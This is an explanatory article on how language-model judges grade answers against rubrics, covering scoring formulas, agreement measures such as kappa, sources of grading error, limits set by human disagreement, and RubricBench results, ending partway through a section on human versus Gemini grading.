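# Why language-model judges misapply correct rubrics, and how closely they can match human preferences

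## How a language model grades text against a rubric

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade text, usually text that another model wrote. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a good answer to a given task must meet. The method comes from education, where examiners have long used rubrics to mark essays. Developers of language models adopted it because most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice, a summary or a letter to a landlord, has no answer key for a program to check. Human experts can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive, so RAND, an American research institute, compared five methods of grading with a model and a rubric instead.

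The resulting grades often differ from those people give. Bad rubrics cause some of the difference, but some remains even when the rubric is right, partly because judges misapply it and partly because people disagree with each other about which answer is better.

### From overall impressions to rubrics

Early LLM judges had no task-specific rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 a question with two answers and asked it to pick the better one. Its choices matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. But overall impressions were easy to sway. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each by adding a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred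 it in 9%.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, that a single overall score comes without reasons, is swayed by cues unrelated to quality, and does not show a developer what to fix. A rubric makes the standard explicit, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses this to distinguish rubric-guided grading from ordinary LLM judging, which typically relies on implicit criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a judge answering yes or no on each criterion also does not have to compare two answers directly or decide what a 7 out of 10 means.

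As of late 2026, three of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of language models, use rubric grading and together carry 35% of the weight, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Researchers also use rubric grading to audit finished products. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and physician-written criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written medical summaries that Google shows with its search results. Developers use rubric grades as rewards when they train new models.

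### One grading call, step by step

Suppose a property manager asks two chatbots for a notice of at most 120 words, telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12 and giving the office telephone number. Notice A is short and clear but leaves out the telephone number. Notice B includes the number, but it is 131 words long and ends with a warning that the tap water will be unsafe to drink until Wednesday, which the manager never said. Both notices include advice to fill a few jugs the evening before.

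Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out in symbols what happens next. The rubric is a set of $K$ criteria $c_k$, each with a weight $w_k$ for its importance. For each criterion the judge receives the task, the answer and the criterion, and returns a verdict $z_k$, true or false. In the common arrangement it writes a short critique before the verdict. An ordinary program then counts each true verdict as 1 and each false one as 0, and works out a score:

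$$\text{score}=\frac{w_1 z_1+w_2 z_2+\dots+w_K z_K}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so the best possible score is 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer that commits the fault "meets" the criterion and loses points.

| Criterion | Weight | Notice A | Notice B |
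|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the day and hours | +4 | met | met |
| Advises tenants to store water | +2 | met | met |
| Gives the telephone number | +3 | not met | met |
| Stays within 120 words | +1 | met | not met |
| Warns of a danger the manager did not mention | −5 | not met | met |

The positive weights sum to 10. Notice A earns 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points and scores 0.7. Notice B earns 4 + 2 + 3 − 5 = 4 points and scores 0.4, so A wins.

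Implementations differ in small ways that can change an average. A notice containing only the false warning would gain 1 point for its length, lose 5 for the warning and score −0.4. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, has weights from −10 to +10, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets the score for a single conversation fall below zero. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any negative score to zero. Two answers scoring 0.7 and −0.4 average 0.15 if the negative score is kept and 0.35 if it is raised to zero. Some tests don't use a weighted sum. In GDP.pdf, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so both notices fail.

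### Pairs, batches and scales

In single-answer, or pointwise, grading, the judge scores each answer separately and the totals are compared. In pairwise grading, the judge reads both answers together and chooses one. A prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives the judge the task, the whole rubric and the two answers, and requires it to choose a winner without explanation, even if the answers are similar. Zheng and colleagues allowed ties. Because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, they also ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

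Pairwise grading requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows, from 45 possible pairs per question with ten models to 190 with twenty. Single-answer grading avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge model. A test can use both methods. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses pass-or-fail rubric checks for whether a model followed instructions and reached the right conclusions, and pairwise comparison for the quality of the analysis and presentation.

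The judge can also be given either one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. Grading Notice A takes five one-criterion calls or a single whole-rubric call, which returns either five verdicts or one overall decision. An overall decision doesn't record which criterion lost the answer its points. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software toolkit for this kind of grading, makes one-criterion calls the default to guard against the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the grade on another. With one-criterion calls, a panel of $N$ judges grading $M$ criteria needs $N \times M$ requests per answer. The audit of Google's summaries used a single judge and a separate request for each criterion, with a median of 12 criteria per summary and 41,180 in all.

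Criteria also differ in the verdicts they allow. "Stays within 120 words" is a yes/no criterion. "How clear is the notice, from 1 to 5?" is a rating scale, which can separate two answers that both pass a yes/no check, but the judge must decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both kinds on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four rating scales, it chose the exact level only 38–58% of the time but came within one step 85–93% of the time. The exact-match rates can't establish which kind of verdict is more reliable, because a guess between two options is right more often than a guess among five.

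### Measuring agreement with people

Comparisons like this need a measure that fits the task. For choices between two answers the usual one is preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the answer that the human label prefers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, a benchmark of answer pairs with human-written rubrics, compute it in effect as

$$\text{preference accuracy}=\frac{m}{n}$$

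where $n$ is the number of pairs and $m$ the number on which the judge's choice matches the human label. A judge that agrees with the label on 82 of 100 pairs has a preference accuracy of 82%, and coin-tossing would get about 50%. The treatment of ties matters. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) counts ties and unreadable outputs as errors and reports accuracy on the remaining pairs separately. If a judge ties on 10 pairs out of 100 and gets 76 of the other 90 right, it scores 76% by the strict count and 84% by the lenient one.

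Plain accuracy misleads on single verdicts, where one outcome is often much more common than the other. If answers meet 80 of 100 criteria, a judge that marks everything "met" is 80% accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria (100% in this case) and on unmet criteria (0%), so this judge scores 50%, the same as guessing. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two measures favour different judges. Of 1,000 test items, 83 were violations. One judge caught 47 of the 83 and correctly cleared 848 of the other 917, for an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 75%. The other caught 63 and cleared 784, for 85% and 81%. Plain accuracy favours the first judge, even though it missed 36 violations and the second missed only 20.

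Kappa handles a related problem, which is that two graders who mark most things "met" will often agree by luck. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa measures how far two graders' agreement exceeds chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two graders each mark 80 of 100 criteria as met, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of criteria by chance. If they actually give the same verdict on 80 of the 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same research reports, the two models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. For rating scales, researchers generally use quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level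 disagreement.

Kappa can be low even when two graders rarely disagree, if they mark nearly all criteria as met. For example, if each marks 95 of 100 criteria as met and they agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges for this reason, and also because it measures consistency between two graders rather than whether the judge is correct. Their second objection assumes that the correct answer is known, but when the only standard is another person's opinion, an evaluation can measure only consistency.

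### Three sources of a wrong grade

A judge's grade can differ from the human label for quite different reasons, and the two notices can illustrate all of them. In the first case, the human label marks Notice A as better.

A specification error arises when the rubric contains the wrong criteria or omits the right ones. Suppose its writer forgot the fifth criterion, which covers invented dangers. Notice B then wins by 0.9 to 0.7, even though the judge gets every verdict right.

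An execution error arises when the judge misapplies a correct rubric. If the rubric includes the fifth criterion again, but the judge overlooks the last sentence of Notice B and marks the fault as absent, Notice B again wins by 0.9 to 0.7. These totals are identical to those from the faulty rubric, so telling the two errors apart requires checking the rubric and the verdicts item by item. The judge got nine of its ten verdicts right but chose the wrong notice, which is why accuracy on single verdicts can differ from preference accuracy.

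Judges can also err by adding requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) documents judges both overlooking requirements and inventing them. In one case, an answer described the filters that GitHub offers for matches with public code, which was acceptable according to the reference label. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as violated because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure. A judge would make the same mistake if it failed Notice A on storing water because the notice did not specify how many litres.

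The remaining source is ambiguity in the human label. In this case the rubric is complete, all ten verdicts are right, and the judge picks Notice A. But the label comes from five property managers, and three of them prefer B because they think a needless warning only leads tenants to buy a few bottles of water, while a missing telephone number leaves them with nobody to call. The label is therefore B, and the judge's choice counts as an error even though two of the five managers agree with it. Another five managers might have produced the opposite label.

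Rating scales have a similar problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) averaged the human ratings and rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. For one set of learners' essays, 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the rounding rule determined those labels.

Better wording can remove some of this disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) examines a rubric for political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Different political traditions understand these terms differently, so the judge has to settle on one reading. Graders of the two notices would also disagree about a criterion like "causes no needless alarm", and a more precise criterion would lead many of them to agree. Irreducible ambiguity is the disagreement that remains among competent people once the task, the context and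 the criteria are all clear. The five managers may accept every item on the list and still differ over how much a telephone number matters compared with a false warning, and no choice of weights would match both groups.

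## What limits agreement when human preferences differ

Three of the five property managers preferred Notice B and two preferred Notice A, so a judge that picks either notice disagrees with at least two of them. Across a set of answer pairs, such splits determine the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with human labels that any judge could reach. If we know how people divide on each pair, we can calculate the ceiling exactly with basic probability.

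### The best possible judge

Suppose a share $p$ of all qualified graders prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. Two graders picked at random agree if both prefer A or both prefer B:

$$P(\text{two people agree})=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A judge gives the same verdict whoever the grader happens to be, so the best it can do is choose the answer that most people prefer. It then matches a randomly picked grader with probability

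$$\max(p,\,1-p)$$

If 60% of graders prefer A, two graders chosen at random agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random grader 60% of the time. The judge does better because it never picks the minority view, as either grader might. A judge that always picks the majority view does at least as well as a second grader for every split. If $p$ is the share of graders who prefer A, two graders agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the judge's agreement rate.

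Many datasets take their labels from a majority of three graders. The majority favours A if all three do, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. When $p$ is at least one half, the ideal judge therefore matches the majority label with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

With $p=0.6$ this comes to 64.8%. People disagree as much as before, but voting cancels some of the minority opinions, so the label is easier to predict.

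Now take a set in which graders split 90–10 on half the pairs and 60–40 on the other half.

| Comparison | 90–10 pairs | 60–40 pairs | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random people | 82% | 52% | 67% |
| Ideal judge and one random person | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Ideal judge and a majority of three | 97% | 65% | 81% |
| A fourth person and a majority of three | 88% | 53% | 70% |
| One of the three and their own majority | 91% | 76% | 83.5% |

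People agree with each other 67% of the time, but this is not an upper bound for a judge, which could reach 75% agreement with single votes and 81% with majority labels. The fourth row gives the human reference for majority labels, measured in the same way as the judge's score. The last row is higher than the ideal judge's score only because each person in it helped make the label.

The ceiling also depends on how many graders label each pair. If 25 graders from the same population vote on each pair instead of three, the ideal judge matches 92% of the majority labels. A ceiling is therefore specific to the labeling method as well as the task.

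The belief that human agreement caps a model's score is much older than LLM judges. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, set out to refute it with simulations, noting that it had persisted even though many real systems already exceeded the supposed limit. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites one of their results, in which models scored 67% and humans 57% on F1, a measure that balances missed items against false alarms. The same paper adds that chance can widen such gaps on small tests. On 100 items whose labels are each 60% certain, a classifier's expected score is 60%, but chance alone can put it anywhere from 50% to 70%.

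*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that when each item has a correct answer, agreement among human annotators gives an upper bound on their average accuracy, even if nobody has observed those answers. The bound applies only to the annotators, so a model's accuracy may exceed it.

A common substitute is to compare single raters with the pooled rating. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates its upper bounds this way and warns that models may exceed them. In the example above, this method gives 83.5% for panels of three, which is above the true ceiling of 81%. For panels of 25, it gives about 76%, far below the true ceiling of 92%.

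### GPT-4 and the voters of MT-Bench

The 2023 MT-Bench result does not show that GPT-4 had reached the limit of agreement with human preferences, although it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. With ties left out, GPT-4 matched human votes 85% of the time on each of the two turns in MT-Bench questions. This was slightly more often than humans agreed with one another, which Zheng and colleagues measured at 81% on the first turn and 82% on the second.

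If two people agree on 81% of pairs, the ceiling on how often a judge can match a single person's vote depends on where the disagreements fall. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, even an ideal judge can only guess on the even splits, and its ceiling is also 81%. If every pair splits about 89–11, the ceiling is 89%. Any other pattern gives a ceiling between these two. GPT-4's 85% is within this range, so GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other and still make several avoidable errors in every hundred verdicts.

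Zheng and colleagues recognized part of this. They pointed out that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people.

The four-point lead also depends on leaving out ties. Excluding them removed about a third of the votes. Ties included every pair on which GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places, so the 85% omits many of the comparisons that were hardest for GPT-4. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched people 66% of the time on both turns, while people matched each other 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second, so the lead shrinks on the first turn and disappears on the second.

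To get an upper bound on agreement, Zheng and colleagues compared individual votes with the majority vote on the same question and found 90–91% agreement without ties. But on the first turn they compared GPT-4 with 1,343 individual votes and 821 majority labels, an average of fewer than two votes per label. With so few votes, each person's own vote weighs heavily in the majority, which inflates the bound. The small number of votes probably also explains why GPT-4 agreed with the majority no more often than with individuals (85% in both cases on the first turn), when larger panels should have produced a clear gain.

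### Measuring the judge and the person alike

Aggregating labels changes the measured agreement between a judge and humans, even when the judge's output stays the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test of this with three human coders per text, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. With the texts, instructions and model outputs all fixed, replacing individual coders with their majority vote raised the models' agreement with humans by 0.08 on average. A majority vote across models raised agreement with individual coders by 0.07. Voting removes some of the voters' idiosyncrasies, whether they are humans or models.

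Comparing a judge with people is unfair when a study measures the judge against pooled labels but measures people against each other. One test in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) examined how well a judge assesses persuasive arguments. Two people agreed on 56% of pairs, and the judge matched the human majority on 72%. Those figures alone don't show that the judge did better than a person. The study also removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the judge with the remaining people. The judge agreed with them at least as often as the removed person did in 84.1% of comparisons, so in this case the judge kept its advantage under a fairer comparison.

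*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines judges of code summaries and of the notes programmers attach to code changes. It finds that when human raters disagree, pooling their labels often makes a judge appear to match or surpass humans. It proposes using a matched human baseline alongside ordinary agreement between people.

The other fair option is to compare the judge's agreement with individual annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other, as *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) does. Six annotators worked in pairs on 90 chatbot responses, deciding whether each response violated a rubric. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The judge can fairly be described as about as consistent as a person, but by the reasoning used for MT-Bench, an ideal judge could have reached somewhere between 89% and 94%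 on such labels.

### A claimed ceiling of 71.4%

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, treat human agreement as a ceiling. They trained a language model to write a separate rubric for each research question, which a judge then used to score two long reports. With their best rubric writer, the judge scored the experts' preferred report higher in 65.68% of test pairs. The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues call a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than from the model's limits.

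At least three of the project's 16 experts, all with a master's degree or higher, judged each pair independently, and the majority decided the label. The 71.4% agreement between two individuals therefore cannot serve as a ceiling for the 65.68%, which measures agreement with the majority label.

What the true ceiling would be depends again on how the disagreement spreads over the pairs. At one extreme, the experts all agree on 42.8% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 57.2%. Two experts then agree on

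$$0.428+0.572\times 0.5=71.4\%$$

of pairs, as observed. An ideal judge gets the uncontested pairs right and half of the rest, so its ceiling is 71.4% too. In this one case Lv and colleagues' figure is correct.

At the other extreme, every pair is equally contested. A split of 82.7% to 17.3% on each pair produces the same 71.4% agreement between two experts. An ideal judge would then match the majority label with probability

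$$3(0.827)^2-2(0.827)^3\approx 92\%$$

The model has covered 73% of the distance from guessing (50%) to a ceiling of 71.4%, but only 37% of the distance to a ceiling of 92%. The claim that it closes most of the gap depends on an assumption about the pairs that the study did not test.

Neither extreme is likely. Agreement varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts, so some pairs are more contested than others. But if subject were the only source of variation, the ceiling would be about 89% even for the arts. The overall ceiling would fall towards 71.4% only if people were almost evenly split on many pairs within each subject.

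Comparing the model with a human expert requires less guesswork. A fourth expert, scored against the majority of the other three, would get between 71.4% and about 77.5%, depending on the same unknown pattern. The model's 65.68% is below that whole range. With roughly 565 test pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the shortfall is probably real but could be small.

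Lv and colleagues also made the choices hard on purpose, because a rubric writer learns little from an obviously weak report. People and a language model filtered out reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, and the experts saw only the two best reports on each question. The 71.4% therefore comes from experts choosing between two good reports, and it is a poor guide to easier material such as RubricBench, where human graders score 92%.

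Some of the remaining error must have causes other than the experts' disagreement. The judge picked the preferred report in only 58.54% of pairs when it used rubrics the same model wrote before training, and in 48.78%, no better than guessing, when it used a set of general rubrics written by people. Better rubrics clearly removed errors, but the results don't show that training removed every error caused by poor rubrics. The judge may also have misapplied some good rubrics, and preference accuracy doesn't measure that.

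Some of the experts' disagreement was reducible. The instructions asked for an overall preference based on usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question, but left the experts to decide how much weight to give each. Agreed weights might have settled some of the splits. Expertise alone doesn't settle them, since physicians also disagree when they grade medical answers.

### Why three raters are too few

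The share of unanimous votes, 57.8% in Lv and colleagues' data, can't show which extreme is closer to the truth, because both predict about 57%. With three votes on each pair, the probability that all three agree is $1-3p(1-p)$ and the probability that any given two agree is $1-2p(1-p)$. Both depend only on $p(1-p)$, so the unanimous share adds no information beyond the pairwise agreement. Ten experts per pair would be enough to distinguish the extremes. They would be unanimous on about 43% of pairs if the contested pairs were all coin flips, and on about 15% if every pair were equally contested.

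The obvious way to estimate a ceiling from a few votes, the "plug-in" method, treats the observed shares as the true ones, which also makes the estimate too high. If people split 60–40 on a pair, three graders will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the pair will look uncontested. The rest of the time they will divide two to one, and the minority will look like a third of the population. On average, the method estimates the minority at 24% instead of 40%. For the example set with equal numbers of 90–10 and 60–40 pairs, it puts the ceiling against single votes at 83.5%, while the true figure is 75%. Adding more pairs would not correct the error, because it comes from having too few votes on each pair.

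Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much this matters in practice. The main dataset, GoEmotions, contains 57,828 short texts that people labelled with emotions, with an average of 3.41 annotators per text. For each text, the error that no classifier can avoid is

$$e^*=1-\max_y p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of annotators in the wider population who would choose emotion $y$. This is the same quantity as the ideal judge's error against one random person, extended from two options to many.

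Inoshita estimated the average of $e^*$, the unavoidable error, in several ways. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the plug-in method gave 25.8%, while the Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB) estimator, which is designed for small samples, gave 39.1%. The classifier Inoshita tested was wrong 38.8% of the time, so it could still improve by 13 percentage points if the plug-in estimate is right, but could not improve if the NSB estimate is right.

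A third method estimates which patterns of agreement and confusion are common across the whole dataset, and uses them to fill in what three votes on a single text leave unclear. This corrects some of the bias, but the result depends on assumptions about how texts resemble each other.

Careless answers can inflate the estimates. If an annotator clicks the wrong emotion, the result is a disagreement that a more careful panel would avoid. Inoshita modelled each annotator as having some chance of answering at random or by habit, and subtracted the estimated effect. The plug-in figure for emotions fell from 25.8% to 19.7%. For a dataset of ironic remarks, the estimate of unavoidable error fell from between 20.6% and 26.1% to 13.9%, almost the same as for a dataset of offensive remarks. Much of the extra disagreement about irony therefore seems to have been noise. With so few annotators, however,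 Inoshita could not fully separate this correction from the small-sample bias.

The comparison also becomes circular if the same votes supply both the ceiling and the labels used to score the classifier, because the ceiling then reflects chance variation in those votes. Inoshita therefore split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier.

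Across all these choices, the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible performance. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the ceiling is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training, rather than as evidence of superhuman skill. After further checks with other settings, the only claim that held throughout was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable.

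Emotion labels differ from choices between reports, so the 33% figure does not carry over to LLM judges, but the width of the range does. A dataset with three votes per item can show that some of the error is unavoidable, but it can rarely show that a model has reached its limit.

### When several ratings are correct

When people split 60–40 between A and B, some of them may have only a weak preference. In the MT-Bench study, whenever a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. People said it was in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. GPT-4's fluent explanations may have swayed some of them, but many apparently had no strong objection to the verdict they had voted against.

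In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this possibility, which they call indeterminacy. An item is indeterminate if more than one rating is correct, because the criterion is vague, the item is ambiguous, or competent people disagree on principle. Most studies nevertheless force each rater to choose a single option. Guerdan and colleagues contrast this forced choice with a "response set", in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

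Forced-choice labels don't show whether a rater would also have accepted another answer. Suppose 100 property managers in each of two towns have to say whether a notice is friendly, and in each town 40 say yes and 60 say no. In the first town, the 60 who said no are sure the notice is unfriendly. In the second, those 60 think either answer would do and happened to pick no. The labels are identical, so in both towns a judge can match at most 60% of the managers, by answering no. But everyone in the second town would accept yes, so a judge that gave that answer would match only 40% of the forced choices but all of the response sets, which include every answer a manager would accept.

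Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must choose one option but may find several reasonable, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same labels. A judge can therefore agree closely with the forced choices but poorly with what raters actually find reasonable.

This affects which judge a developer selects, because judges also differ in how they choose when more than one option seems acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues asked commercial models to rate the same items both ways, ten times each, on properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. They then estimated how often a model that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the probability ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another. Two judges can therefore accept much the same options and still differ when forced to choose one.

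Each of several agreement measures was then used to choose a judge, which was tested on two practical tasks: filtering, or deciding which outputs to suppress, and estimating the proportion of outputs that had some property. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on a common measure of how far a judge's ratings diverge from people's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the proportion of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that proportion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

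The size of these effects in real use is less certain than the mechanism. The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, varying how often a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range for this rate from the models. If, when unsure, people choose much as a particular judge does, forced-choice agreement will mislead less. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may differ less from each other.

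One proposed remedy is to tell raters exactly what to do with a borderline item, for example by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it. The definition is essential because an extra option gives raters one more thing to disagree about unless they all apply it the same way. MT-Bench let people vote for a tie, and when ties counted, two people gave the same answer only 63–67% of the time.

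Where a task can't be made so precise, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and comparing how often people and the judge find each option acceptable. This is more work for raters and may cost more, but a developer who already has forced-choice labels doesn't have to start again. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items was enough to estimate how people choose one option when they find several acceptable. Judges selected using that estimate were almost as good as those selected when this was known exactly.

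## Experiments that supply a correct rubric

An experiment can separate specification errors from other causes of wrong grades by giving the same judge different rubrics for the same answers, including one that experts wrote. Zhang and colleagues did this with RubricBench, a benchmark of 1,147 answer pairs that they released in March 2026. Every judge was more than 20 percentage points more accurate with the expert rubrics than with rubrics it wrote itself, but no judge got much above 85%.

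### Three conditions on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues took their pairs of answers from existing public test sets covering chat, instruction following, science and maths, coding, and safety. They kept complicated requests, and pairs in which surface features make the worse answer look better. Nine annotators who knew the subjects then wrote the rubrics from the request alone, as lists of separate yes/no criteria. A rubric written after reading both answers could simply describe the preferred one.

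In one pair, a user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and worked out a total. The criteria in the human rubric are whether the answer notices the missing information, avoids calculating from a guess and requests what it needs, so the first answer wins. A model-written rubric covered the arithmetic instead, and the answer that asked for the rate failed because it contained none.

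Each judge graded the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric the same model had written from the request, and with the human rubric. When it had a rubric, the judge checked both answers against every criterion and then chose a winner. The prompt did not allow a tie.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
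| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below chance, which is possible only because the pairs are misleading. Writing their own rubrics raised most judges' accuracy by only a few points, and using the human rubrics instead raised accuracy by a further 22 to 28 points. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, got 42% of pairs wrong with its own rubrics and 15% wrong with the human ones. Most of the judges' errors with their own rubrics were therefore specification errors.

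Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the judges scored within three points of each other. A score on 1,147 pairs has a margin of error of about plus or minus two points, so these differences mean little. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge without a rubric and the worst of the six with a human rubric. These similar scores could mean that the judges have all reached the agreement ceiling, or that they all make similar mistakes.

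### Differences between domains

The gains were uneven across domains, as the results for two of the judges show.

| Domain | Gemini 3 Flash, own rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, human rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, own rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Science and maths | 65.2% | 84.4% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
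| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 31.3% | 95.0% |
| Chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 61.3% | 79.7% |

The human rubrics changed results most in safety, which became the easiest domain for both judges. In one pair, a user asked for a lurid description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric required a short, respectful refusal, but a model's rubric required the sensory details the user requested, so the judge rewarded the answer that complied. A judge that faithfully follows rubrics like the model's will get most safety pairs wrong.

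On instruction following, DeepSeek scored 14 points lower than Gemini with the same rubrics and pairs. Disagreement among people can't explain this gap, because it limits both judges equally, so DeepSeek must have made many execution errors that Gemini avoided. Gemini did worse on science and coding. Accuracy also varied with the grading procedure, from 80.6% to 85.3%, when Zhang and colleagues tried three published ways of applying a checklist with Gemini 3 Flash and the human rubrics. Some of the shortfall therefore depends on which judge developers pick and how they prompt it.

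Even part of a good rubric helped. With two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4%, compared with 58.0% using its own full rubric. With eight, it scored 85.3%, the same as with the full human rubric. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% with two criteria to 72.7% with eight.

Generating more rubrics did not have this effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when Zhang and colleagues sampled four generated rubrics and 46.8% when they sampled 32. Extra samples seem to add little because the generated rubrics miss so many of the human criteria. Rubrics written by five different methods covered 26% to 54% of those criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched nothing in the human rubric.

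### People and Gemini with the same rubric

To find out how much of the remaining error came from the judge, Zhang and colleagues picked 100 pairs at random and asked two experienced annotators to grade them. The annotators used the human rubrics and, separately, rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini graded the same pairs with both sets of rubrics.

| Grader | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
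| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

With the human rubrics, Gemini missed 17 pairs and people missed 8. If the two annotators are treated as a single grader, Gemini got between 9 and 17 pairs wrong that a person with the same rubric got right. The number is 9 if Gemini missed all 8 of the pairs that people missed, and 17 if they had no misses in common. The simplest way to divide the 17-point shortfall, attributing 8 points to whatever also causes people to err and 9 to the model, assumes that Gemini missed all 8.

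The uncertainty in the 9-point gap depends on this overlap too. For unrelated misses, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{100}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{100}}\approx 4.6\text{ points}$$

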